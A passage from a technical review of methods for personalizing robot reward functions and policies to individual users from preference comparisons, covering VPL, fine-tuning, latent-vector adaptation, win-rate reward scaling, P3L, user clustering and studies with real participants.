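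Fine-tuning may be more sensitive to mistaken answers than encoding. Hejna and Sadigh train the reward model until it matches 95% of the answers. If 12 of a user's 48 answers are wrong, a model that matches 95% of them can disagree with at most two, so it must fit at least ten of the mistakes. An encoder trained on people who make mistakes can learn to give a single answer less weight, because overreacting to one answer worsens its predictions of the held-out answers, which training penalizes. No robot experiment has yet tested whether this makes encoders more robust than fine-tuning.

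Fine-tuning also produces one reward function and no posterior. Hejna and Sadigh estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between their three networks. Using this disagreement to choose questions clearly helped on Drawer Open but made no difference on some other tasks. Three networks with the same training data can also make the same error. VPL's posterior measures uncertainty about the user more directly, if its variance is accurate.

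### Changing only z

Adapting a whole network may be unnecessary. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) found that freezing successive layers in MAML's inner loop at test time did not reduce accuracy on classification problems, which suggests that the starting weights already contained the features that new tasks needed. If the same is true of reward models, a robot could adapt only a small part of the network.

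*One Adapts to Any* (2026) takes this approach with language models. Its reward for each user is a weighted sum of shared base rewards. The inner loop adapts only the user's weights, while the outer loop improves the starting weights and the base rewards. Kalra and colleagues also weight a fixed set of preference directions, but they calculate the weights directly from the answers, without gradient steps.

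The same idea works with a latent vector. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to personalize simulated robot movement without a reward model. A diffusion planner generates a trajectory by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. In pre-training, another network compresses part of a recorded trajectory into a vector z of 16 numbers, and the planner learns to use z to reconstruct a different part. Pre-training requires no rewards or comparisons, and similar trajectories end up with similar values of z.

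For a new user, the planner's weights stay fixed. The method starts with two random vectors, then adjusts z_w until the planner is good at reconstructing the clips the user preferred and z_l until it is good at reconstructing the rejected ones. To generate new behaviour, it combines the planner's noise predictions ε for the two vectors:

ε(z_w) + u × [ε(z_w) − ε(z_l)]

With u at 0.02, this moves the planner slightly further from the rejected behaviour. It improved scores by 1–3% over z_w alone.

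The method in effect imitates the preferred clips instead of learning from comparisons in the Bradley-Terry sense. Its loss adds up reconstruction errors for the preferred and rejected clips separately, so pairing each preferred clip with a different rejected one would not change the result. If a user had to choose between two bad carries, the method would still treat the preferred one as an example to copy.

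Ng and colleagues tested the new method on simulated hopper, half-cheetah and walker robots with 10, 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. It consistently beat both LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and fine-tuning the whole planner. Its advantage was largest with few comparisons, when fine-tuning often made the planner behave worse than it originally had. Fifty comparisons were generally enough for the method, although it needed 100 on one of the six datasets.

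Too much training also did less harm when only z was optimized. All the methods performed best after about 5,000 updates. Performance with an optimized z then fell slightly and levelled off, while performance with fine-tuning kept falling, and fell quickly after 30,000 updates. This matters for a home robot because there may not be enough test data to tell when to stop training.

In these benchmarks the preferred clip was always the one with the higher task reward, so Ng and colleagues also tested the method with three people. Each person labelled 100 pairs of walking styles by a consistent rule, such as keeping the body upright with the front knee bent. They later voted for the result that best matched their rule, and the new method received the vast majority of votes against two of the strongest alternatives. The result is promising, but three people are too few to show how well the method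 works for users in general.

Ng and colleagues did not compare their method with an encoder that infers z from comparisons. Their search starts from a random z and takes thousands of updates, while an encoder could provide a much better starting point in one forward pass. *VISTA* combines the two. Its encoder first estimates the mean of z from a person's survey answers, and 100 optimization steps then refine that estimate to reduce

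L(z) + (λ/2) ‖z − z₀‖²

where L(z) is the prediction loss on the person's own answers and z₀ is the encoder's estimate. The second term penalizes moving far from the encoder's estimate.

Suppose z is a single number, a cup user's reward for the fast carry minus their reward for the slow one. The user has chosen the fast carry three times, but the encoder estimates z at 0.5, which gives that choice a probability of only 62%. If L is the sum of the losses on the three answers and λ is 1, refinement raises z to 1.2 and the probability to 77%. If λ is 10, z rises only to 0.61 and the probability to 65%. Without the penalty, z would keep growing, because the user has never chosen the slow carry.

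The penalty helps prevent overfitting when a user has given few answers, but it also limits corrections when the encoder's estimate for an unusual user is badly wrong. *VISTA* alternates between refining the training users' vectors and training the reward model on the refined vectors, so that the model works well with refined values of z. While choosing questions, it updates the posterior with the encoder alone, so the user does not have to wait for the optimization after every answer.

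It is unclear how much refinement helped, because *VISTA* does not report its model's accuracy without it. The refined model predicted people's answers better than a model with no information about them, but that improvement could have come entirely from the encoder. Refinement should help most when the amortization gap is large. Testing this directly would only require running the trained model with and without the 100 refinement steps.

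### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared an encoder with gradient-based adaptation on the same robot tasks using the same comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh did not test an encoder, nor did Ng and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues tested both approaches, but with rewards rather than comparisons.

Existing results on the half-cheetah come close to answering this question but cannot settle it. Hejna and Sadigh's method learned an unseen target speed of 1.5 metres per second after about 100 comparisons, while ANOLE adapted to new speeds after ten, two of them wrong on average. But ANOLE does not use an encoder on the new task, and it reused a policy that had already been trained on many speeds, while Hejna and Sadigh trained a new one. A fair test would use the same pre-training tasks, comparisons and policy-training method for every approach, and include both familiar and unfamiliar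 users.

| | Encode the comparisons | Optimize only z | Fine-tune the reward model | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes for a new user | z | z | Network weights | Design |
| Computation | One forward pass | 100 steps in *VISTA*, about 5,000 for Ng and colleagues | Up to 40 steps or more per round of questions | Published settings |
| Storage per user | Up to 32 numbers for VPL in control tasks | 32 numbers | Over 390,000 weights for Hejna and Sadigh | Published settings |
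| Few answers, familiar user | Can work well | Beat fine-tuning a planner with 10–100 comparisons | Can overfit | Separate experiments |
| Many answers | Limited by the encoder and the available values of z | Limited by the available values of z | Can keep improving | Theory, and experiments with rewards |
| Wrong answers | Can learn to give them less weight | A penalty can limit their effect | May fit them | Mostly plausible argument |
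| Uncertainty | Posterior over z | None from the optimized z alone | Disagreement between networks | Design |
| Unfamiliar task or user | Often fails | Works only if a suitable z exists | Can adapt with enough data | Theory, and experiments with rewards |

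## How does an inferred reward become robot behaviour?

Encoding and fine-tuning both give the robot a reward function for the new user, but the robot needs a policy to act on it. It can train a new policy on r(s, z) with the user's z held fixed, or feed z into a policy π(a | s, z) that the designer trained in advance for all values of z.

### A new policy for each user, or one for everyone

Training a policy for every user is slow. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did this for 100 simulated users of simple walking robots, with rewards from VPL. It took 28 hours, or about 17 minutes per user, and each policy needed 1.2 million steps of practice. A real robot that acts 20 times a second would need almost 17 hours for that many steps, so this option usually requires a good simulator.

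A shared policy is trained before the first user arrives. The robot then adds z to the policy's input, as PEARL does, and can act immediately. The network has to be larger, because one policy must produce the behaviour that any user might want. Poddar and colleagues used two layers of 256 units for a few users but four layers of 1,024 units for more than five, which is nearly 50 times as many weights between the hidden layers.

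A designer can test a shared policy at many values of z before using it around people, but it may still behave badly if a user's z is unlike those it trained on. A policy that the robot has just trained for one user is untested, and it may have learned to exploit a mistake in the reward inferred for that user.

### Training a shared policy from recorded data

Poddar and colleagues trained their shared policies by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour and no new practice. They had 4 million recorded steps for the maze and 5,000 trajectories for the task where a robot arm moves a box. The recordings contain no rewards, so the reward model has to supply them:

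1. Take a recorded trajectory and draw a z from the prior.
2. Label every state in the trajectory with r(s, z), or with the reward of the state that follows it.
3. Store z alongside the states, actions and rewards.
4. After labelling all the trajectories, train π(a | s, z) with an algorithm called implicit Q-learning.

A recorded trajectory that ends at the red corner of the maze gets high rewards if z represents a user who prefers red, and low rewards if z represents one who prefers blue. It can therefore be a good example for one user and a bad one for another.

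Implicit Q-learning avoids relying on actions that nobody recorded. It learns a value Q for each recorded action and a value V for each state, where V is close to the value of the best actions recorded in that state. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by e^(10 × (Q − V)). Poddar and colleagues chose the factor of 10.

Suppose the robot turned left in half the recordings and right in the other half, and this user's reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. With their other settings, V is 0.9. Left then gets a weight of e¹, or about 2.7, and right gets e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, so the policy almost always turns left.

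### When rewards come in different sizes

The example worked because the two values were 1 apart, but comparisons only loosely determine the size of that gap. If a user always chooses left, a reward difference of 5 fits the answers almost as well as one of 50, so the size of the learned rewards depends largely on arbitrary details of training. It also depends on how consistently the user answers, which is different from how much the user cares.

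Suppose the reward model assigns 50 to left and 0 to right for one user, and 0 to left and 5 to right for another. Each user has a firm preference, but training a shared policy on both users' rewards causes two problems.

One is in the critic, the network that estimates Q. If its estimates are 10% too low for both users, the errors are 5 and 0.5. Training minimizes squared errors, which are 25 and 0.25, so the first user's error adds 100 times as much to the loss.

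The other problem is in the policy. Dividing every reward by 50 brings the first user's gap to 1, as in the example above, and that user gets the right turn almost every time. The second user's gap becomes 0.1, so the preferred action has only e¹ times the weight of the other, and the policy takes it 73% of the time. Raising the setting of 10 would help the second user but make the first user's policy overreact to small errors in the critic.

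### Replacing rewards with win rates

Poddar and colleagues noticed that although rewards differ in size between values of z, the probabilities the model predicts always lie between 0 and 1. They therefore replaced each reward with a win rate:

1. Draw 1,000 comparison states at random from the recorded data.
2. For a state s and the trajectory's z, compute the probability σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z)) that the user would prefer s to each comparison state s′.
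3. Average the 1,000 probabilities and use the result as the reward for s.

The table shows this calculation for two users who want to reach the same corner of a maze. Each of the three states is compared with all three, including itself, and has a 50% chance of beating itself.

| State | Raw reward, user 1 | Raw reward, user 2 | Win rate, user 1 | Win rate, user 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
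| Far from the goal | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Halfway | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At the goal | 4 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

User 1's win rate at the goal is (0.98 + 0.88 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.79. The gap between the best and worst states was five times as large for user 2 as for user 1 before the change, but is only 16% larger after it.

A win rate is a Borda count, the same score that a pooled reward model learns from a mixed crowd. Here it doesn't harm minorities, because the model computes it separately for each z. However, it discards the strength of each preference. If the goal were worth 1,000 to user 2 instead of 20, its win rate would still be 0.83. This matters only if the sizes of the raw rewards are meaningful, and they mean little for a user who never gives contradictory answers.

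Win rates are also always positive, so in a task that can end early, the policy may collect more reward by taking longer to finish. Kalra and colleagues avoided a similar bias in their experiments by making every episode the same length.

Poddar and colleagues compared win rates with three alternatives on the maze, and win rates led to the highest success rate. Leaving the rewards unscaled did worse, as did maximum normalization, which divides all rewards in the dataset by the largest reward across all z. Batch normalization, which divides the rewards for each z by their average over a sample of states, did very badly, probably because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so the average can be close to zero or negative. For example, rewards of −1.3, 0 and 1 have an average of −0.1, and dividing by it gives 13, 0 and −10, which reverses the user's preferences.

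On the box-moving task, maximum normalization did about as well as win rates, which Poddar and colleagues attribute to the lack of poor trajectories in the data. Their household tasks needed no scaling because the robot makes a single decision and takes the option with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, as Kim and Choi do for each user. This would give both users in the table rewards of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It also keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which win rates distort. Poddar and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

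### When the right behaviour is missing

Offline training can combine parts of different recordings, but it cannot reliably produce behaviour that none of them contain. If every recorded carry is fast, a user who wants the cup carried slowly will get a fast carry even with a perfect reward function, so more comparisons would not help. An algorithm less cautious than implicit Q-learning might try a slow carry, but it would have no evidence about what would happen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this as a common failure, in which the policy picks an action the data does not cover because the critic overestimates its value.

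Conversely, a method can look better than it is when the data already contains the behaviour users want. In the box-moving data, a program had carried the box to one of the two places that users might prefer, chosen at random. A policy that copied this data without any reward would put the box in the right place about half the time, so the inferred reward was needed only to select between the two skills.

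Rare values of z cause a related problem. Suppose z is one-dimensional, the prior is a standard Gaussian and a new user's z is 3. If 5,000 trajectories each use one z sampled from the prior, only about seven will have a z above 3, and those seven may not include any behaviour this user likes. The KL term makes such users less common but cannot rule them out.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* with a different kind of shared policy, which they train on recorded data before seeing any comparisons. Another network turns each state and action into a vector b with as many entries as z, and the reward is the dot product z · b. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is roughly σ(z · b_A − z · b_B), where b_A and b_B are the averages of b over each clip. With b fixed, finding z from the answers is a form of logistic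 regression, which has no local optima worse than the global one, and the policy can use the resulting z immediately.

But pre-training had drawn its values of z from a standard Gaussian, regardless of the task. On a simulated walking task, the z that best fitted the comparisons lay far from the vectors for the clips in the data. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the networks and z together on the comparisons. Their full method outperformed existing offline methods on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation, but fine-tuning loses much of the speed of a ready-made policy. Fine-tuning also adapts the networks to one set of preferences at a time, so a robot with many users would have to store separate weights for each.

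### Why accurate predictions can lead to bad behaviour

The usual test of a reward model is how many held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. Kalra and colleagues show how little this can reveal about behaviour. In a simulated kitchen, one user wanted a robot arm to open the microwave, another to move the kettle and a third to flip the light switch. The researchers trained two versions of their reward model, one that linked answers from the same person and one that didn't, and used implicit Q-learning to train a policy on each.

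| What the user wants | Accuracy with links | Task success with links | Accuracy without links | Task success without links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave | 84% | 53% | 84% | 70% |
| Kettle | 83% | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Light switch | 85% | 97% | 84% | 0% |
| Average | 84% | 80% | 83% | 24% |

For the light switch, two reward models differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, but the policy trained with one nearly always succeeded and the policy trained with the other never did. Each accuracy comes from only 45 held-out pairs per training run, so small differences mean little, and the test could not be used to distinguish the useful reward from the useless one. Kalra and colleagues do not explain what went wrong with the reward model whose policy failed.

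One possible cause is that the policy changes which behaviour the reward model has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that accurate predictions on the original data do not guarantee accurate predictions for behaviour that was rare or absent there. Suppose the robot reached the table in every recorded carry, and a user always preferred the slower of two carries. A reward for moving slowly would predict all of this user's answers, but a policy trained on it could get an even higher reward by standing still.

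Training also favours behaviours whose reward is overestimated. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good, and each one's predicted reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero for a behaviour picked at random, but 2.5 for the one with the highest predicted reward. A test on random pairs measures the error for randomly picked behaviours, not for those a reward-maximizing policy selects.

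In experiments reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that optimizing a wrongly learned reward pushed the policy into regions outside the reward's training data, where it earned high predicted rewards but low true ones. Mistaken answers, missing information about the state, and irrelevant features that happened to correlate with good behaviour all made the problem worse.

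A learned reward can also fail without a policy exploiting its errors. Yang and colleagues also tried fitting a Bradley-Terry reward first and calculating z from it, which led to much worse walking than the true reward did. They call this over-optimization, but no policy had trained on the learned reward, which was used only to pick a z for an existing policy. A simpler explanation is that the learned rewards, which had bunched together in the middle of the range, gave the wrong z.

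A reward can also be accurate but hard to learn from. For example, the reward given only when the door is open correctly ranks every open door above every closed one. Kim and Choi looked for this problem among simulated users who wanted a half-cheetah to run at different speeds. They trained a reward model for each user until it predicted at least 90% of held-out comparisons, then trained a policy on it from scratch. For a target speed of 5, the user's true satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.001 after 3.2 million steps.

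Their remedy, CurriPO, uses other people's rewards as stepping stones:

1. Train a policy on one user's reward and save it.
2. Score every saved policy with every user's reward model.
3. Set aside the users whom no saved policy serves reasonably well yet. From the rest, choose the one with the worst service.
4. Continue training on that user's reward, starting from the saved policy that suits the user best, and save the result.
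5. Repeat, then give each user the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

This raised satisfaction at a target speed of 5 from 0.001 to 0.445, while visiting the same stepping stones in random order reached only 0.128. The reward models could therefore support much better behaviour, and the failure came from policy training. CurriPO took only 1.6 hours for 100 users because the users share the saved policies, which makes it a compromise between one policy per user and one for everyone.

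Offline training can also hide the flaws in a reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that offline algorithms can learn the right behaviour from the wrong rewards, because they stay close to the recorded data, which often favours good behaviour. This may be why Zhou and Biyik's policies were only competitive, even though their reward models predicted preferences as well as or better than the alternatives.

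How a policy is trained can matter as much as the reward. Kalra and colleagues trained policies on VPL's rewards, either offline from recorded data or with new practice, in a task where an arm reaches for one of four goals. The practised policy scored higher than the offline one for one user (19.7 against 1.5) and lower for another (21.1 against 35.7). The offline policies also received a reward at every step instead of once per episode, so the use of recorded data may not explain all of the difference.

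Accuracy is still worth improving. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong correlation between the accuracy of reward models and how well simulated robots learned from them. But it measured accuracy by how far each predicted reward was from the true one, which is a stricter test than ranking pairs and is not possible with real users.

A designer can instead test the policy itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording real measures of success, such as whether the cup arrived without spilling, separately from the reward used in training. The user can also compare examples of the robot's new behaviour, which would quickly reveal a policy that stands still. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, as did Hejna and Sadigh. In VPL, the user answers all the questions before the personalized policy acts, so they have no chance to correct its behaviour.

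## How well do these methods personalize robots to individual users?

VPL gave different users the behaviour they wanted in its designers' simulated tests, but in a later comparison by another team, it predicted preferences no better than a reward model that is the same for every user. Several studies have personalized physical robots to real people, but none used an encoder trained on earlier users' comparisons.

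### VPL's simulated tests

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four tasks, and all the users were programs with fixed preferences.

| Task | What users disagree about | What the robot decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | Which of two coloured goals to reach | How to move at every step |
| Box | Which of two places on a table the box belongs in | How to move the arm and gripper at every step |
| Bowl | Which of five places in the home the bowl belongs in | One choice of place |
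| Tidying | Whether to sort kitchen objects by material or function | One choice of place |

In the maze, a simulated user compares two positions and prefers the one with the shorter route to their goal. VPL's policy reached the right goal about as often as a policy that received the goal directly, while policies trained without information about the user settled on a wrong one. However, the simulated user's answers are more helpful than a person's would be. They are based on distance along the corridors, so the learned reward can guide the robot even where the route first leads away from the goal. A person might pick the position closer to the goal in a straight line.

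In the box task, the simulated user prefers one of two places for the box, and the user's score is highest when the box is there and the gripper has let go of it. VPL put the box where the user wanted it, while the other methods chose between the two places at random.

The household tasks are much simpler robotics problems, because the robot could already move around, pick things up and put them down, and only had to choose where to put them. For the bowl, the single reward model learned the majority's preference for the desk, but VPL usually found each user's favourite place. In the tidying task, VPL's choices matched the users' preferences perfectly after enough questions.

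Poddar and colleagues then made two of the tasks larger. In a maze with ten goals, VPL still reached individual users' goals more often than the alternative, which used one goal for everyone. With 100 users who each ranked the five places for the bowl, VPL again clearly beat the methods that ignore the user.

The test with 100 users is less demanding than it sounds. The robot always takes the bowl to the user's top choice of five places, so it needs only five different behaviours. Five places also form only ten pairs, so a user could compare every pair. A real robot could ask where the bowl goes. Comparisons are more useful for preferences that people find hard to put into words, such as how a movement should feel, and none of the four tasks involved that kind of preference.

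### P3L, a method with fixed preference directions

In October 2026, Kalra and colleagues compared VPL with their own method, P3L (Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning), on harder control tasks. P3L has no encoder that maps comparisons to z. It uses principal component analysis to find a few fixed preference directions, such as "faster" and "slower", and a new user's reward for a clip is a weighted sum of the clip's scores along them. Directions that predict the user's answers well get more weight. The weight of direction w is proportional to

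exp(average of log σ(w · (φ(A) − φ(B))))

where φ(A) is the vector for the clip the user preferred in each pair and φ(B) is the vector for the clip they rejected. In the cup example, suppose the user always chooses the fast carry. The direction "faster" predicts each answer with probability 0.88, and "slower" predicts it with probability 0.12. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the two ends partly cancel, leaving 0.76 of the reward for speed.

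P3L accepts any number of answers because its formula averages over them. The average has the same weakness as the one in NP-BTL, since ten identical answers produce the same weights as one.

P3L has two versions, which differ in how they train the clip vectors. The version with links between answers pulls together the vectors of clips preferred by the same person and pushes apart those of clips preferred by different people. The version without links pulls together the vectors of two partly hidden copies of the same clip and pushes apart those of different clips. This second version learns what makes clips distinct, whether or not any user cares about those differences.

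### How well the methods predicted preferences

The tests covered a simulated car, an arm reaching for one of four goals, a humanoid and a kitchen robot. Each simulated user cared about exactly one objective, such as driving fast or moving the kettle. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over users and five training runs.

| Task | Answers P3L used per new user | Single reward model | VPL | P3L with links | P3L without links |
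| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 30 | 70% | 67% | 85% | 79% |
| Reaching | 60 | 55% | 52% | 93% | 94% |
| Humanoid | 250 | 76% | 75% | 88% | 78% |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 15 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 90 | 53% | 51% | 84% | 83% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 180 | 55% | 52% | 78% | 72% |

VPL never clearly beat the single reward model, and the results from the two-task kitchen indicate why. The single reward model averaged exactly 50% in every run because the two users disagree on every pair. VPL's accuracy for each user varied by nearly 40 points between runs, but its average over both users stayed at about 50%. Over all five runs, VPL got only one more of its 250 predictions right than a model that ignores the user would. It was therefore giving both users nearly the same rewards, as it would after posterior collapse.

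Most of these tests use more answers per user than ANOLE's ten comparisons. Kalra and colleagues report that P3L stayed near 90% accuracy on the reaching task with smaller sets of answers, but the humanoid results are based on 250 answers from each new user.

### How well the robots behaved

Policies trained on the learned rewards show larger differences. For the first three tasks, the table gives the average score on what each user cared about. For the kitchen, it gives the share of attempts in which the robot did the user's preferred task.

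| Task | Single reward model | VPL, recorded data | VPL, new practice | P3L with links | P3L without links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 4.3 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Reaching | 16.7 | 16.1 | 20.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Humanoid | −48.4 | −51.3 | −46.2 | −10.5 | −38.8 |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 27% | 36% | – | 83% | 33% |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 18% | 13% | – | 80% | 24% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 0% | 10% | – | 66% | 5% |

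P3L with links did best on every task except driving. In the four-task kitchen, it flipped the light switch in nearly every attempt and turned the burner knob in 38% of them. VPL opened the microwave 41% of the time and never succeeded at the other three tasks.

The version of P3L without links is much less convincing, although Kalra and colleagues present learning from anonymous data as a main advantage of the method. This version predicted preferences better than VPL on all six tasks, but its policies did slightly worse than VPL's in the two-task and four-task kitchens.

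VPL's higher average on the driving task needs a closer look, because the three users wanted very different things:

| What the user wants | Single reward model | VPL, recorded data | P3L with links | P3L without links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High speed | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Right-hand lane | 15.9 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| No collisions | −6.3 | −6.2 | −11.0 | −20.5 |

VPL's lead over P3L comes almost entirely from the user who wanted to avoid collisions, and the single reward model worked equally well for that user. Kalra and colleagues attribute VPL's score to training on recorded data, because a policy that practised with the same VPL reward averaged only 4.4. They did not train P3L's driving policies on recorded data, which might have improved P3L's score too.

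P3L's score of −20.5 in the last row is worrying. Each drive lasts 30 steps, with a penalty of 1 for every step after a crash, so the score suggests that the car spent about two-thirds of the average drive in a crashed state, even though this user cared only about avoiding collisions. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the recorded clips contained too little variety for this preference. Whatever the cause, a car's ability to avoid collisions should not depend on a user's answers.

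### Users unlike those in training

Kalra and colleagues also left one user out of training and then adapted to that user with 30 answers. On the reaching task, P3L predicted 100% of the new users' preferences with links and 94% without them, while VPL predicted 42%. On the driving task, P3L predicted 81% with links and 78% without them, while VPL predicted 43%.

On the reaching task, VPL got every answer wrong for one new user and every answer right for another in all five runs, a split that can't be seen in its average. Thirty answers should easily have corrected a model that was always wrong, so they apparently had little effect on its rewards. Accuracy was again a poor guide to behaviour, as VPL's policy scored 21.6 for the user whose preferences it always got wrong and 17.5 for the one whose preferences it always got right.

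P3L probably succeeds with new users because some of the goals are opposites, such as left and right, and P3L keeps both ends of every direction. If a training user wants the right-hand goal, P3L can also represent someone who wants the left-hand one. This success may not extend to users who care about something absent from the training comparisons, such as keeping the arm away from a laptop.

### VPL's disadvantages in the comparison

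Kalra and colleagues were testing their own method, and some of their settings put VPL at a disadvantage. On the humanoid, VPL inferred each user from a single comparison, while P3L used 250. They had tried 5 and 25 comparisons, but VPL's encoder then produced invalid numbers in place of z. The same happened in the kitchen with 30 comparisons, so they used 20 there.

These failures probably stem more from the encoder's design than from the idea of a latent variable. In the original control tests, users compared single states, but the humanoid clips last 150 steps, with 376 observed numbers per step, so each comparison of two clips contains about 113,000 numbers. If the encoder took all of them as input, 25 comparisons would give it 2.8 million numbers. An encoder that first summarized each clip, as P3L does, might have avoided the problem.

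VPL also had less training data than in its original tests, which used thousands of annotated sets. Kalra and colleagues trained on between 100 and 2,400 pairs of clips per task. This is a more realistic amount for a robot company, but it suits a method with fewer parameters to learn.

The reaching result is harder to dismiss, because VPL still scored 52% when Kalra and colleagues tried context sets of 6, 30, 120, 300 and 600 comparisons. This is good evidence that the published control version of VPL does not transfer easily to new tasks. It is weaker evidence against encoders in general, because the comparison did not include an encoder with attention, NP-BTL, or the changes to VPL that prevent collapse.

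P3L's reward model also trained much faster. On the humanoid, VPL took five hours, while P3L took 7 seconds with links and 14 seconds without them. P3L's times are so short that they may not include training the network that represents the clips, which P3L keeps frozen. They also exclude training the policy, which P3L does from scratch for each user. On the reaching task, that took 7 million steps of practice, which would take about four days on a real arm that acts 20 times a second.

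### One policy for each group of users

Kim and colleagues question whether a robot maker should personalize its robots to individual users at all, given the work of validating every policy before release. For a medical exoskeleton in the United States, that work includes software validation, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation.

The clustering method PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering) trains one policy for each group of users. It learns the groups by alternating between two steps. First, it assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels. Then it retrains each group's reward model, giving members' labels a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0.05.

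The small weight for outsiders stabilizes the reward models of groups with few members. Suppose two of 30 users form a group, and each user provides 50 labels. The two members contribute 100 labels, and the other 28 users contribute the equivalent of 70. This prevents the group's reward model from overfitting to two people, but if their preferences are unusual, it also pulls the model far towards the majority.

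Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking or running robots. The 30 users were programs that gave different weights to three qualities, including steady posture and energy efficiency, and each labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. When the labels had no mistakes, PREC with three or five groups satisfied users more than VPL, a single policy, or a separate model for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

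On the hopper robot, grouping users worked much better than training a separate model for each one when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels per user, separate models produced the highest average satisfaction. Grouping is therefore a good choice when users will give little feedback, but it loses information about people who are willing to give more.

Grouping users can also leave some of them badly served. On the four-legged Ant robot, the least satisfied 30% of users scored about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.47 for all users. These figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from grouping rather than from training the policies.

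The comparison with VPL is limited. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild VPL for good-or-bad labels, and it had data from only 30 users to learn how people differ. An encoder should benefit from more users even if each gives few labels, but they did not test this.

Their argument about validation also applies to latent-variable policies, though less directly. A shared policy is one network, but it behaves differently for each z. Testing three values for each dimension of an eight-dimensional z would require 6,561 tests. A designer could instead approve a short list of z values and give each user the one nearest to the encoder's estimate, which would keep the advantages of groups.

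### Real people and physical robots

Experiments with simulated users cannot show whether people like how the robot behaves. ANOLE's participant and the users in Hejna and Sadigh's study followed assigned goals rather than their own, and Hejna and Sadigh trained their policies for a real Franka arm on simulated answers. Exoskeletons provide some of the best tests of personal preference because the wearer feels the robot's behaviour directly.

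In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight healthy people compared pairs of assistance patterns from a hip exoskeleton. The system chose which pairs to show and learned a separate reward function for each person. Participants ended up with distinct preferred patterns, and their choices stayed consistent when the researchers offered an altered pattern as an alternative, so the system could learn real differences between people. Participants generally favoured assistance synchronized with their own movements. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also uses preferences to tune a hip exoskeleton, searching for one person's best settings.

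In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) personalize robots that act beside or on a person, starting with a policy that can already do the task. They argue that learning a policy from scratch wastes people's answers on basic skills that every user wants. Their method, PbARL, fits a reward model to one user's comparisons, then trains a second network to adjust the policy's actions while leaving the policy itself unchanged. The loss keeps each adjusted action close to the original and encourages the adjusted actions to follow the order that the user's reward gives them.

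The first part of the loss leaves room for personal style by allowing small adjustments to the original actions without penalty, while discouraging changes large enough to spoil the task. At the usual setting, it equals d + max(0, 1 − d), where d is the squared distance between the original and adjusted actions. This stays at 1 while d is below 1, then grows with d.

Wang and colleagues tested PbARL on a simulated caregiving benchmark and with eight people in the real world. They report that PbARL satisfied users more than existing methods did and damaged the robot's basic performance less. PbARL's variational autoencoder encodes robot actions and does not infer a new user's preferences from a few comparisons. Each user needs a new reward model and further training.

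In *Improving through Interaction*, people ranked several behaviours at once to teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small social robot how to make expressive gestures. The system samples many candidates near its current best estimate, sorts them into clusters and shows one from the middle of each, so the options are easy to tell apart and improve over time. Users preferred this method to the alternatives, which suggests that how a robot collects feedback affects how people feel about personalization.

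In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six comparisons for each tabletop or navigation task, and the researchers then ran the learned rewards on physical robots. Six comparisons is close to what a home user might tolerate. But the researchers scored the learned rewards against a known true reward, which implies that participants were judging by a standard they were given.

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied a caregiving robot that touches a person with its whole arm. Eight people rated the robot as it wiped their arms and legs, and seven preferred the adaptive controller to a fixed set of rules. None had visible mobility limitations, so they had to imagine needing help.

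A common limitation is that studies test people who don't depend on robots. The exoskeleton participants in Ramella and colleagues' study were healthy, and the 42 participants in a preference study for *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) were university students aged 18 to 32. People who depend on a robot may want different things from it and may have less energy for answering questions.

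Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, argue that comparisons demand too much physical and mental effort from users with paralysis, even when the robot chooses only the most informative pairs. They use spoken or written feedback instead. They also object that preferences can be inconsistent, giving the example of a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it is startling. This preference is consistent, because the value of speed depends on noise. A neural reward model can represent that dependence, but a weighted sum of speed and silence cannot.

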